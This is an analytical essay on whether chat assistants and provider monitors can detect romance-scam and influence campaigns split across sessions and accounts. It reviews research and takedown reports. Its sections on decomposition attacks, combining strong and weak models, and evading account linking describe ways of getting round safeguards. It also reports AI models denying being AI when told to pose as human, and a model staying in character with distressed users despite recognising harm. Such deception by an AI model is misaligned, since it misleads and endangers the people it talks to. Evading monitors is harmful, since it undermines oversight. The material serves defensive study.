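# Can AI Assistants Detect and Refuse Manipulation Campaigns Spread Across Sessions?

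## What a manipulation campaign asks of an assistant, and what the assistant can see

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving people into handing over money, information or access. Phishing is its most familiar form. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as persuasive communication that induces someone to do something harmful, such as downloading malware. They find that a typical message has four parts: a made-up situation or identity, an instruction, some pressure to comply, and a link or other means of carrying out the instruction.

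A phishing email makes contact, builds trust, and seeks money or access in a single message. Slower schemes, such as romance scams, spread these stages over weeks. They contact many strangers, build trust with the few who reply, and then take money or access from those who have come to believe the story. Most of the work is writing, which chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude do well in many languages.

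A campaign is a series of requests to an assistant that serve one plan to deceive or defraud people, even if the requests come from different conversations or accounts. A session is one conversation with the assistant, and by default it starts without the text of earlier conversations. Whether anyone can notice a campaign depends first on how much of it they can see at once.

A hypothetical operator poses as an engineer working abroad and writes to a widow he found on a dating site. He wants her to pay into a trading site that his group controls. Over three weeks, he asks a chat assistant for five things, each in a new chat.

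| Day | What the operator asks for | An honest user who asks for the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translate a short greeting | A student writing to a host family abroad |
| 5 | Polish a reply so that it reads naturally | A nurse answering a colleague in her second language |
| 11 | Summarise a long chat | A father catching up on a football team's group chat |
| 16 | Draft a warm answer to someone who feels low | A man whose friend has just lost a parent |
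| 20 | Explain how a deposit into an online trading account works | A first-time investor |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a matched benign request, meaning an honest user's request for the same thing the campaign needs. Nothing in the operator's five requests breaks a rule. The fraud depends on who is writing to whom and why, and the assistant has those facts only if the operator types them in. The summary request on day 11 reveals the most, because the operator has to paste in the conversation, but even then a reader would see two people getting on well.

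### What the model has in front of it

A language model answers from its context window. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a "working memory". Each message and answer in a chat adds to the window.

The model carries nothing over from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Within a chat, the software around the model resends the earlier messages with each request. When the operator opens a new chat on day 20, the model receives his question about deposits and any instructions the provider adds to every chat. It does not receive the greeting, the polished reply or the information about the widow unless something adds them to the new chat.

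Memory features sometimes let an assistant see information from earlier sessions. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved notes and files, but it does not retain every detail and looks for earlier context only when that is likely to improve a response. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, stores notes by topic, keeps a separate memory for each project, and excludes "incognito" chats.

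The companies built these features to make answers more useful to the person asking, not to detect fraud, and that person can edit the notes or switch them off. A note that the operator is courting a widow abroad might help the model recognize a possible scam when he asks about deposits, but it might equally help the model write her a warmer letter.

An operator who wants no memory can open a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says users can run such a chat without personalization, and that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The provider can therefore hold text that the model does not have when it answers the next question.

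OpenAI already gives its model some information from earlier chats to address a different kind of danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about worrying things in earlier chats. A separate model writes the notes, the service keeps them for a limited time, and the assistant receives them only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant. Turning off memory does not disable this. OpenAI reports that, in tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI ran the tests itself and does not give the underlying rates, so it is unknown how often responses were still unsafe.

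Still, the mechanism is close to what the operator's case needs, because a summary from day 11 could change how the model reads the question on day 20. But the summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the areas OpenAI says it may explore next are biology and cyber safety, not fraud. Fraud would also be harder to cover, because the summaries record signs of distress or harmful intent, and the operator shows neither.

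As the two companies describe them, memory and safety summaries don't give the model access to other accounts' chats. If one of the operator's colleagues asks the deposit question from his own account, the model has no record of the widow.

### Three settings that people confuse

Discussions of "multi-turn" misuse often run together three situations in which the evidence sits in quite different places.

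Escalation happens within one chat. The user starts with something harmless and moves by small steps towards a request that the model would have refused at the start. Our operator would be escalating if he began with the greeting and ended, in the same chat, by openly asking for a script to cheat a widow. All the evidence is in one context window, and the final answer is itself forbidden. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the dividing line, because an attack of this kind still needs the model to produce a problematic output, which a filter that reads outputs could detect.

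When one user spreads the pieces of a campaign over several chats, each answer is acceptable on its own, and no context window holds more than one piece. The provider can still compare the pieces, because they share an account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from a threat report, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any job-seeker might, and it helped with each request.

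When the pieces are spread over several accounts, they lose that common label too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether requests are linkable from who ends up with the answers. Requests are linkable when the provider can tell, from evidence such as accounts, timing and network routing, that they come from the same person or group. Linked requests may come from a family that shares a login, while a single operator may receive the answers to several unlinked ones. The paper also proves limits on what any monitor can do when the links are missing.

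An operator could also send all five innocent requests in a single chat. That would not be escalation, since none of the requests is forbidden, but the provider would not have to search for them in separate chats.

### Where the idea of decomposition comes from

A decomposition attack splits a task that a model would refuse into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described the idea before it had that name, calling it a "Mosaic Prompt". The paper writes the forbidden result as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a piece that a filter would allow and S is the structure that joins them. A filter can check each piece, but if the user asks for each in a separate context, it has no access to the other pieces or S. One of the paper's examples is spyware assembled from two small programs and a company email asking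 the recipient to download an attachment, so the idea included social engineering from the start.

They also state a limit that matters for fraud, which is that the attacker has to know S already. Someone can get every letter of the alphabet from a model and be no closer to a secret, because arranging the letters requires knowing the secret. For a weapon or a hard piece of software, S may be most of the difficulty. But our operator already knows the order of a romance scam, and he needs the assistant for fluent prose in the widow's language.

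Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) added a second model in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observed that many harmful tasks combine hard but innocent parts with easy but malicious ones. An attacker can send the innocent parts to a strong model with good safeguards and do the malicious parts with a weak model that rarely refuses. In their main test, the goal was working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never produced it, and Llama 2 70B, the weak one, succeeded at most about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the method does not depend on them. The strong model writes ordinary secure code, as it should, and better refusal training would not change that.

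Their test closest to fraud asked for tweets that would lower a particular person's opinion of a politician. The weak model, Mistral 7B, invented three harmless tasks that also required drawing conclusions from someone's old tweets. Claude 3 Opus solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the real task. The combination beat either model alone, by 5% when the tweets targeted one person and by 33% when they targeted two at once. GPT-4 simulated the targets using the tweet histories of accounts tied to a Russian disinformation operation, and no person read the generated tweets. The experiment shows that decomposition can help produce persuasive text, but it is little evidence of how much that text would persuade a real person.

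The name "decomposition attack" comes from the 2024 work of Glukhov and colleagues, who automated the whole process. An attacker's model writes sub-questions, puts them to the target model, extracts what is useful, and combines it. To measure success they asked how much more confident the attacker's model became in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

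The first factor gives trivial gains little weight. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the formula gives the larger rise a hundred times the weight.

The test used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, with a safety filter checking every input and output. It compared decomposition with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewording the forbidden request until it gets through. With Mistral 7B as the attacker's model, decomposition leaked 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for PAIR. The filter raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack, which typically took six exchanges, and 1.15 per PAIR attack. On the chemistry questions, decomposition's lead in leakage with the same attacker model was small enough to be chance. The flag counts are more informative about detection, because they show that most decomposition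 attacks set off the filter rarely or never.

### Why a better filter for single requests does not settle it

Sun and colleagues flatly deny that a more accurate classifier would distinguish the operator's request for a warm letter from other requests. The output of a classifier of single requests depends only on the text, so if the operator and the grieving man's friend send the same words, it returns the same value for both, however accurate it is.

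Suppose one in a thousand people who send those words is running a scam (an invented figure). From the words alone, even the best possible classifier can only assign each sender a 0.1% probability of being a scammer. The assistant can then either refuse everyone, turning away 999 honest people for each scammer it stops, or answer everyone, including the scammer.

In practice, a manipulative operator's requests are seldom identical to an honest user's, and careless wording may reveal the operator. Better classification helps in those cases, but not when the operator asks only for what an honest user would ask for, and in the same way.

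A service that cannot tell the two apart could still limit how much its answers reveal. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a defence that randomly returns empty replies, often enough to keep the expected leakage of each answer below a bound ε. The defence cannot account for an attacker's earlier questions, because the attacker can ask them in separate contexts. Under a suitable independence condition, k questions can leak up to kε in total. The service must therefore release less per answer to guard against a larger number of questions.

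If a service will tolerate no more leakage over a whole campaign than one fully informative answer could cause, and the campaign asks five questions, the service must cut each answer's expected leakage to a fifth of that limit. That means answering only one such request in five, including those from the student, the nurse and the football father. This is hopeless as protection against romance scams, and the measure fits them badly anyway, because it counts dangerous knowledge while the operator wants messages written. Still, it shows that a defence that ignores history achieves safety by withholding answers it owes to honest users.

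The alternative is to use the history of requests. A monitor is a separate program or model that reads an assistant's traffic and can flag or block it. A stateless monitor judges only the current request or session, while a stateful one also uses earlier requests. A stateful monitor could therefore connect our operator's courtship with the question about deposits. The combination suggests manipulation, but an honest person could also court a widow online and trade shares.

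### Refusing, blocking and banning

"The AI refused" can describe three different events, and they depend on different evidence.

The model refuses when it declines, in its own answer, to do some or all of what the user asked. OpenAI, for example, trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and help with the rest where it safely can. The model decides whether to refuse based on what is in its context window.

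A monitor blocks a request by stopping it from reaching the model or by withholding the model's answer, even if the model was willing to respond. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that providers need this kind of monitoring because improving the model will never make it immune to failure. They argue from engineering practice rather than a trial, but their argument explains why monitoring is kept separate from the model. The monitor can consult logs that would be too large or inappropriate to include in a user's chat.

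A provider bans a user by suspending or closing their account. Brown and colleagues centre their account of defence on bans: the provider tracks each account's use over time and blocks only that user once it has enough evidence of misuse. A ban is the most severe of the three measures. A nurse who is banned by mistake loses the whole service, rather than help with one email. Bans also tend to come late. If the evidence against the operator is sufficient only on day 20, he has already sent the widow three messages that the assistant helped him write, and he can open another account the same afternoon.

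## The romance-scam study: what operators ask chat assistants to do

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how scammers use chat assistants. The researchers interviewed people from inside scam compounds, ran an experiment on trust, and tested whether commercial filters detect the fraud. They studied romance baiting, in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. It is commonly called "pig butchering", a term the researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims.

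Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers spoke to 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly people whom traffickers had forced into the work. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and field contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of recording. They interviewed only people who were physically safe, so workers still under guard are probably underrepresented.

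### Hook, line and sinker

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages. In the first, the hook, workers contact strangers in bulk, often through a dating profile or by pretending to have texted the wrong number. In the first few conversations, they learn the person's age, job, family situation and investment experience. They drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and try to move the others to an encrypted app, out of reach of the dating site's checks.

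The line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker writes every day, shows interest in the victim's life, and keeps up the persona of someone attractive and well-off. The worker mentions investing in passing at first, and later as something the persona could teach the victim.

In the sinker stage, the victim deposits money on a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. Early withdrawals often work, which makes the platform look genuine. The scammers then press for larger deposits and, when the victim tries to take the money out, make up fees and freeze the account.

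The study's best-known figure, that 87% of scam labour is conversation, comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers mapped the division from insiders' accounts, including floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by HR personnel. Roughly 260 people worked on the hook and line stages. The other 40 or so handled the sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical infrastructure. The paper's abstract presents the figure as true of the whole industry, which data from one division can't establish.

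Still, the reason for the imbalance probably holds elsewhere. Workers have to approach many strangers to find a few promising ones, then message each of those few daily for weeks. The theft is short, and bosses reserve it for their most skilled people because a mistake then wastes all the earlier work.

Usually one person builds the relationship and another takes the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers. One said of the final stage, "I do not know how they cheat the money", because another team took over the account once the relationship was stable.

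This makes detection harder than in the example of the engineer and the widow. That operator did everything himself, so a monitor with access to his history could see both the courtship and his question about deposits. In a compound, a colleague would handle the deposit, perhaps from a different account or without an assistant. The full history of the worker who did the courting might contain nothing about money beyond a few boasts about successful investments.

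### What the workers asked for

From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 they interviewed in this period said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Thirty mentioned VPNs, which disguise a user's location and so weaken one signal a provider could use to link accounts. They were told to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

The work was mostly copying and pasting. In the study, a use is "routine" if at least 75% of these interviews included it and "emerging" if fewer than 35% did. The last column below is an assessment of what each task would reveal, which the researchers did not measure.

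| Task | How common | What the assistant receives | Could it reveal the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the tone of a message | Routine | A rough draft and the style wanted | Rarely |
| Translate a message | Routine | The message and a target language | Rarely |
| Draft a reply from chat history | Routine | The victim's last messages, or the whole dialogue | Sometimes, if the history is long enough |
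| Write variations on an opening message | Emerging | A request for many versions of a "wrong number" text | Often, even from one request |
| Answer several victims at once | Emerging | Parallel dialogues with different people | Yes, if one monitor can see them together |

Requests to polish or translate a message reveal almost nothing about the scam, because the assistant receives a single message without being told who is sending it or to whom. A worker who wants to sound like an upper-class professional makes the same request a job applicant might. One insider said, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English", and preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could vary the emotional tone.

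The request for variations on a wrong-number text is different because few people other than scammers need them. A researcher or a fraud trainer might, but such benign requests are rare enough that an assistant could reasonably ask what the texts are for. Unfortunately, this was one of the less common uses, and a scam compound can write its opening messages without AI.

The remaining task, drafting replies from chat history, is both routine and informative. A long history might show a persona who is always about to travel, avoids video calls and has recently started talking about cryptocurrency. A worker who pastes only the last two messages reveals far less. If the same worker pastes in a second dialogue, in which the same persona is falling in love with someone else, the evidence of a scam becomes much stronger, but only for a monitor that has kept the first dialogue.

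Even a complete dialogue does not show who is asking. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, which the company estimates is up to three times as often as others use it to run them. Many of the people checking for scams have reason to paste in the same conversation a scammer would. If the widow does so and asks whether her engineer is genuine, she needs an answer, but an assistant that refused whenever it recognised a romance scam would turn her away too. The useful evidence is which side of the conversation the user wants help with, and a victim who still believes the story may also want help with a reply.

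Other evidence supports what the interviews found about workers' requests. OpenAI found that most scammers' requests were fairly simple tasks like translation, and that members of one network it banned often pasted in messages from their targets and asked the model to continue in character. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reprints Reuters interviews with three former compound workers. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, posed as a wealthy investor to American estate agents and copied their questions about cryptocurrency or local housing markets into ChatGPT. Reuters could not verify every detail of his story, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed from the compounds. His requests revealed even less than a translation request would, since a question about house prices in a Texas town contains no trace of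 a relationship.

Some compounds have since moved beyond copying and pasting. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), which carries an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme "FRONTLINE", describes specialised chat software built mainly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A worker who used such software in Myanmar said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. The software could help a provider detect a campaign, because requests from many workers may arrive through one developer's account, which links them. It could also make detection harder, because it can send each message with only as much context as its makers choose.

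### A week of conversation with two strangers

The interviews show that workers value ChatGPT, but they don't show whether its writing wins people's trust, so Gressel and colleagues simulated the line stage with volunteers. They recruited 36 people from the first author's university community and affiliated networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew for unrelated reasons, leaving 22 participants from 12 countries.

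Each volunteer spent seven days texting with two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers said the study was about how people form relationships online. They did not say that one partner was an AI agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries. The other partner was a person from the university with six hours of training. Both partners followed an agenda that the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversations platonic. An ethics board approved the deception, and the volunteers learned the truth at the end.

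On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's request to sign up to a trading platform. The volunteers then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted and felt connected to each partner.

They trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about seven out of a thousand experiments. The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). It was weaker for reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076).

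Of the 22 participants, 46% (about ten people) installed the app the AI partner recommended, and 18% (about four) installed the human partner's. The paper gives no p-value for this difference, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the trust result. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact paired test gives p = 0.03. If one person installed only the human's app, p rises to 0.07. The AI also presented its app as a productivity tool, while the human presented theirs as a puzzle game, so the apps may explain some of the difference.

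It is also unclear whether the AI won because it wrote better. Volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages. Some described it as a good listener, and one called it "almost addictive". Part of its advantage may have been persistence, because the researchers had built it to restart the conversation after a long silence. That would also matter in a compound, where each worker has dozens of conversations to keep going.

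The human partners also differed from real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat of violence. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, along with the small sample, the short duration and the volunteers' agreement to chat every day. Nobody lost money, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. Both AI models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The experiment is good evidence that an AI could win a stranger's trust over a week of text, but only weak evidence that it would beat a professional at taking someone's money.

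Some volunteers suspected the AI partner during the week, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible, but choosing between two partners is also much easier than noticing unprompted that something is wrong. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been trained to admit to being an AI, but all denied it when instructed to pose as human.

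None of the insiders had reported a line stage that ran entirely on AI, mainly because, they said, forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. Within months, someone had automated this kind of chat at scale for a different type of fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep messaging. The studio also hired real people for live video calls.

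The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A model can therefore detect harm without refusing, even within a single answer.

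### Why three filters caught nothing

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether three filters that companies offer to developers would detect a romance scam: Meta's Llama Guard 3, which sorts text into categories of harm that include non-violent crime; OpenAI's Moderation API; and Google's Perspective, which scores how toxic a comment is. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so the Perspective result will soon be only of historical interest.

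The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues because they could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before the sinker stage. GPT-4.1 checked that the expected tactics were present, and three human experts reviewed a random 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, the researchers generated 250 tax scams, 250 online-shopping scams and 250 ordinary chats.

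They ran each filter on one turn at a time. If any turn set it off, they counted the whole dialogue as flagged.

| Dialogues (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers reached the headline result of 0.0%, which is not in the romance-baiting row, by inspecting the flagged romance dialogues and judging every flag to be mistaken. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classed a line of affectionate teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers report this as a false-positive rate of 100%, which is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest users whom the filter would flag. The closest figure to that second share is in the bottom row, where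 no filter exceeded 0.4%.

All 250 dialogues were scams, and OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of them, so its recall by the usual definition was 18.8%. The researchers' figure of 0.0% better reflects whether the flags would help stop a scam, although it depends on their reading of the flags. A reviewer who received a harassment alert about a friendly joke would dismiss it, and the scam would continue. The flags also seem to result from the length of the conversations, which ran for seven days at 30 to 50 turns a day, or around 280 messages. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,300 would flag about 19% of conversations that long.

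The filters failed for two reasons, which the test does not separate. First, OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive or toxic language, and fraud can be polite. They also missed the tax scams, even though those used threats and urgent demands. Second, a filter that reads one turn at a time cannot detect a scam that builds over a week of harmless-looking messages. Llama Guard does cover crime, and it caught nearly all the tax scams, but the romance scammer's messages, such as one asking whether the victim has eaten lunch, showed no sign of crime.

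A fraud filter that read the whole dialogue might have done better, and later researchers have built monitors that do this. Even so, it would have found no theft, because the dialogues ended before the sinker, the stage when the scammer takes the victim's money. The study's researchers deliberately stopped there because they expect human specialists to keep handling the money even if AI takes over the rest.

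Besides using these three tools, OpenAI and Anthropic investigate and ban accounts using evidence that no developer's filter receives, so the zero result does not measure how many scammers they catch. But the test was generous in giving the filters every message from both sides of the conversation, whereas a worker who pastes single sentences into ChatGPT gives the provider only fragments.

A small later test suggests that context matters. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to name the stage of a romance scam from short texts they had collected from Reddit. It was right for 74.1% of the texts about the trust-building stage, but for only 28.6% of those about the first request for money. It mistook the other 20 for later requests in a continuing scam. The error is understandable, because a first request for money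 reads much like a later one. Every text came from a scam, and many were victims' own accounts, so the test does not show how often the model would mistake an honest relationship for a scam.

Gressel and colleagues propose that monitors should look for patterns across a conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to finance. This addresses the weakness they found in the filters. But their interviews suggest it will work less well when a compound hands a victim from one worker to another, because the intimacy and the finance can then be in different people's chats. The messaging platform that carries the whole relationship is better placed to detect the pattern than the company whose assistant polished some of the sentences. Workers know this, so they move victims to encrypted apps.

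Their other technical proposal is for users to test a suspicious partner with small tasks that people still do better than AI, such as certain kinds of counting. This could expose a fully automated agent, at least until models learn the task, but not a human worker who uses ChatGPT for his English. The dating-app studio also already had people on hand to prove they were real.

### Help that works at once

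In a decomposition attack as Glukhov and colleagues described it, the pieces are worth little until someone joins them, so a monitor that blocks an essential piece may leave the attacker with nothing. In romance baiting, each translated message is useful on its own. The worker sends it as soon as he has it, and it influences the victim when they read it, so there is no finished product for a monitor to recognise or last piece for it to withhold.

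For this kind of fraud, how much help a campaign receives before a monitor flags it therefore matters as much as whether the monitor flags it. If a monitor flags a worker only on day 20, a ban does not undo the victim's attachment to the person she thinks has been writing to her. The ban may still save her money if the courtship falters before the sinker, but a senior colleague may be about to take over anyway.

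The victim's trust does grow over those weeks, but it is in her mind, where the provider cannot inspect or delete it. She is the one person who can still stop the theft, so a warning that reaches her on day 20 could achieve more than a refusal to the worker that day.

It is harder to say how much each piece of help adds. The experiment compared an autonomous agent with an unaided person, but did not test a person using ChatGPT, the arrangement the insiders described. Evidence for the value of a single polished message therefore comes mostly from the workers themselves. One man Reuters interviewed had specialised in romance scams after a compound forced him to work as a scammer in 2022. He said the chatbot's writing made victims "trust more in us". Romance scams flourished on scripts and human labour before chat assistants existed, and a worker who could not get help from ChatGPT could go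 back to those methods. His writing would be worse, and he might not be able to write to a victim in Portuguese at all.

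## How OpenAI found a scam network in Poipet

Poipet is a Cambodian border city that journalists and researchers have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned earlier that year. OpenAI considers it very likely that the network originated in Cambodia, and likely that it operated in or around Poipet. The investigation began after a lead from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. As far as the published account shows, WhatsApp, which carried the scammers' messages, noticed the network first, rather than ChatGPT or a monitor reading its traffic.

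### What the accounts asked for

The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and often combined them. Some workers used a dating persona to build trust before bringing up cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as a gambling site whose bonuses were about to expire, or as police officers collecting fines.

OpenAI divides the funnel, the path from first contact to payment, into a "ping" (outreach), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). These roughly match the hook, line and sinker from the compound interviews. OpenAI saw all three in Poipet. The workers had ChatGPT write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram. They used romantic language, promised guaranteed returns and asked victims to keep the conversations secret. Finally, they told victims to pay an activation fee or an invented fine and to send a screenshot of the transfer.

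Workers in the compounds usually hand a victim to a colleague before any money moves, so one worker's history would rarely show all three. OpenAI was looking at many workers at once, which may be why it could see them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes such a handover in an earlier Cambodian case, "Date Bait". A fake dating agency flirted with Indonesian men through a "receptionist" persona, then passed them to a "mentor" who pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The receptionists relied partly on software running on OpenAI's models and the mentors used ChatGPT, so OpenAI held records from both sides of the handover.

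Some of the requests from Poipet looked suspicious on their own. The network also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and a fake trading screen. A designer might want a mock trading screen, but hardly anyone has an honest use for a forged passport. OpenAI reprints some of these images, so the model evidently fulfilled some of the requests. A stricter check on individual requests might have stopped the worst of them, so Poipet is an imperfect example of a campaign split into requests that each look harmless.

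Staff also used the accounts for the compound's office work. They drafted internal announcements, translated messages to one another, and kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. This activity is much harder to explain innocently than a translated greeting, but a filter built to recognise romance scams would not check for it.

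### What the published account leaves open

| Question | What OpenAI discloses about Poipet |
|---|---|
| What was the first signal? | A lead from WhatsApp, with no description of its content |
| How many accounts were there? | A "coordinated network", with no number |
| What linked them? | A shared pattern of deception, with no explanation of how investigators connected the accounts |
| How long did they run? | No start date; the ban came "earlier this year" |
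| What did the model refuse? | No mention of any refusal |
| How many honest accounts did investigators review or ban by mistake? | Nothing |
| How much harm did the network do? | Possibly hundreds of targets, and losses of thousands of dollars for some victims, all from the scammers' own unverified messages |
| Did the operators come back? | OpenAI "took steps" to make that harder, but gives no result |

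OpenAI has a good reason not to explain exactly how it linked the accounts, because the next compound would know what to change. That reason is much weaker for withholding the number of honest accounts under review, or the time between a network's first request and its ban. That time would show how long the scammers had ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's reports on other cases fill a few of the gaps by analogy. In one, OpenAI noted that a small set of accounts wrote in Simplified Chinese, worked mainland Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs. Many honest people also fit that description, so these signals could do little more than support an existing suspicion.

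OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour. The same month, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported a new ban on accounts working for a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The Poipet operators probably tried to return as well, but whether they succeeded is unknown outside the company.

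### Evidence in the paperwork

The best-documented refusal in these reports involves political manipulation rather than fraud. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

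Investigators searched for a hashtag named in the status report and found it on memes posted to X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October onwards. Almost nobody had seen the memes, and the most popular one on Pixiv had 108 views.

The model made the right decision with the information it had, but the campaign ran anyway. OpenAI learned this only because the user still had an account and pasted the report into it. An immediate ban would have denied him further help, but investigators would also have lost their best evidence. A provider that suspects a campaign must choose each day between banning the user and gathering more evidence, and in a romance scam, waiting harms a victim.

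OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two cases, one of which involved mostly the same kind of paperwork. A false front here is an invented journalist or organisation that spreads an operation's message while appearing independent. The Russian group in the report ran a fake research centre in Latin America and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to unnamed superiors, and fake material made up a minority of the work.

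Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for a Russian operation. They had no deceptive purpose, so no monitor could have found one in their requests, even if they had used ChatGPT for every page.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives wanted a shortcut, and that "it helped get them caught". An employee who wants credit for the work has to explain to the boss how the pieces of a campaign fit together, so the report supplies the structure that Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues called S.

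The scammers behind Date Bait did the same. They had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to him, and his "kill value", the sum they hoped to take at the end. A monitor would not need to link any accounts to find such a report suspicious. So a single session may contain evidence of a campaign even when the operator spreads it across many sessions.

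Internal reports are not a dependable clue, though. OpenAI can most easily find and understand operations whose staff write their reports in ChatGPT, while a group that uses it only for translation may never appear in a published case. The share of known cases with internal reports is therefore poor evidence of how many campaigns leave them. An operator who reads about these cases in the news can also write his reports by hand, or with a model on his own computer.

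Honest people handle these documents too. A journalist or a charity helping someone who has escaped from a compound might ask for a translation of a leaked status report. Some users made their role clear, though, such as the scam workers OpenAI mentions who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

In the second false-front case, by contrast, an Iranian group used ChatGPT on the material it published. It had ChatGPT polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft pitches to editors under seven invented names. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets. Polishing an essay on foreign policy is an ordinary request, like translating a greeting. The deception was largely in the byline, and an investigator has to look outside the chat to confirm that the author does not exist.

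### What investigators add, and how late they arrive

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles such cases. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts, and use what they learned to improve the automatic safeguards. OpenAI handles its cases in much the same way.

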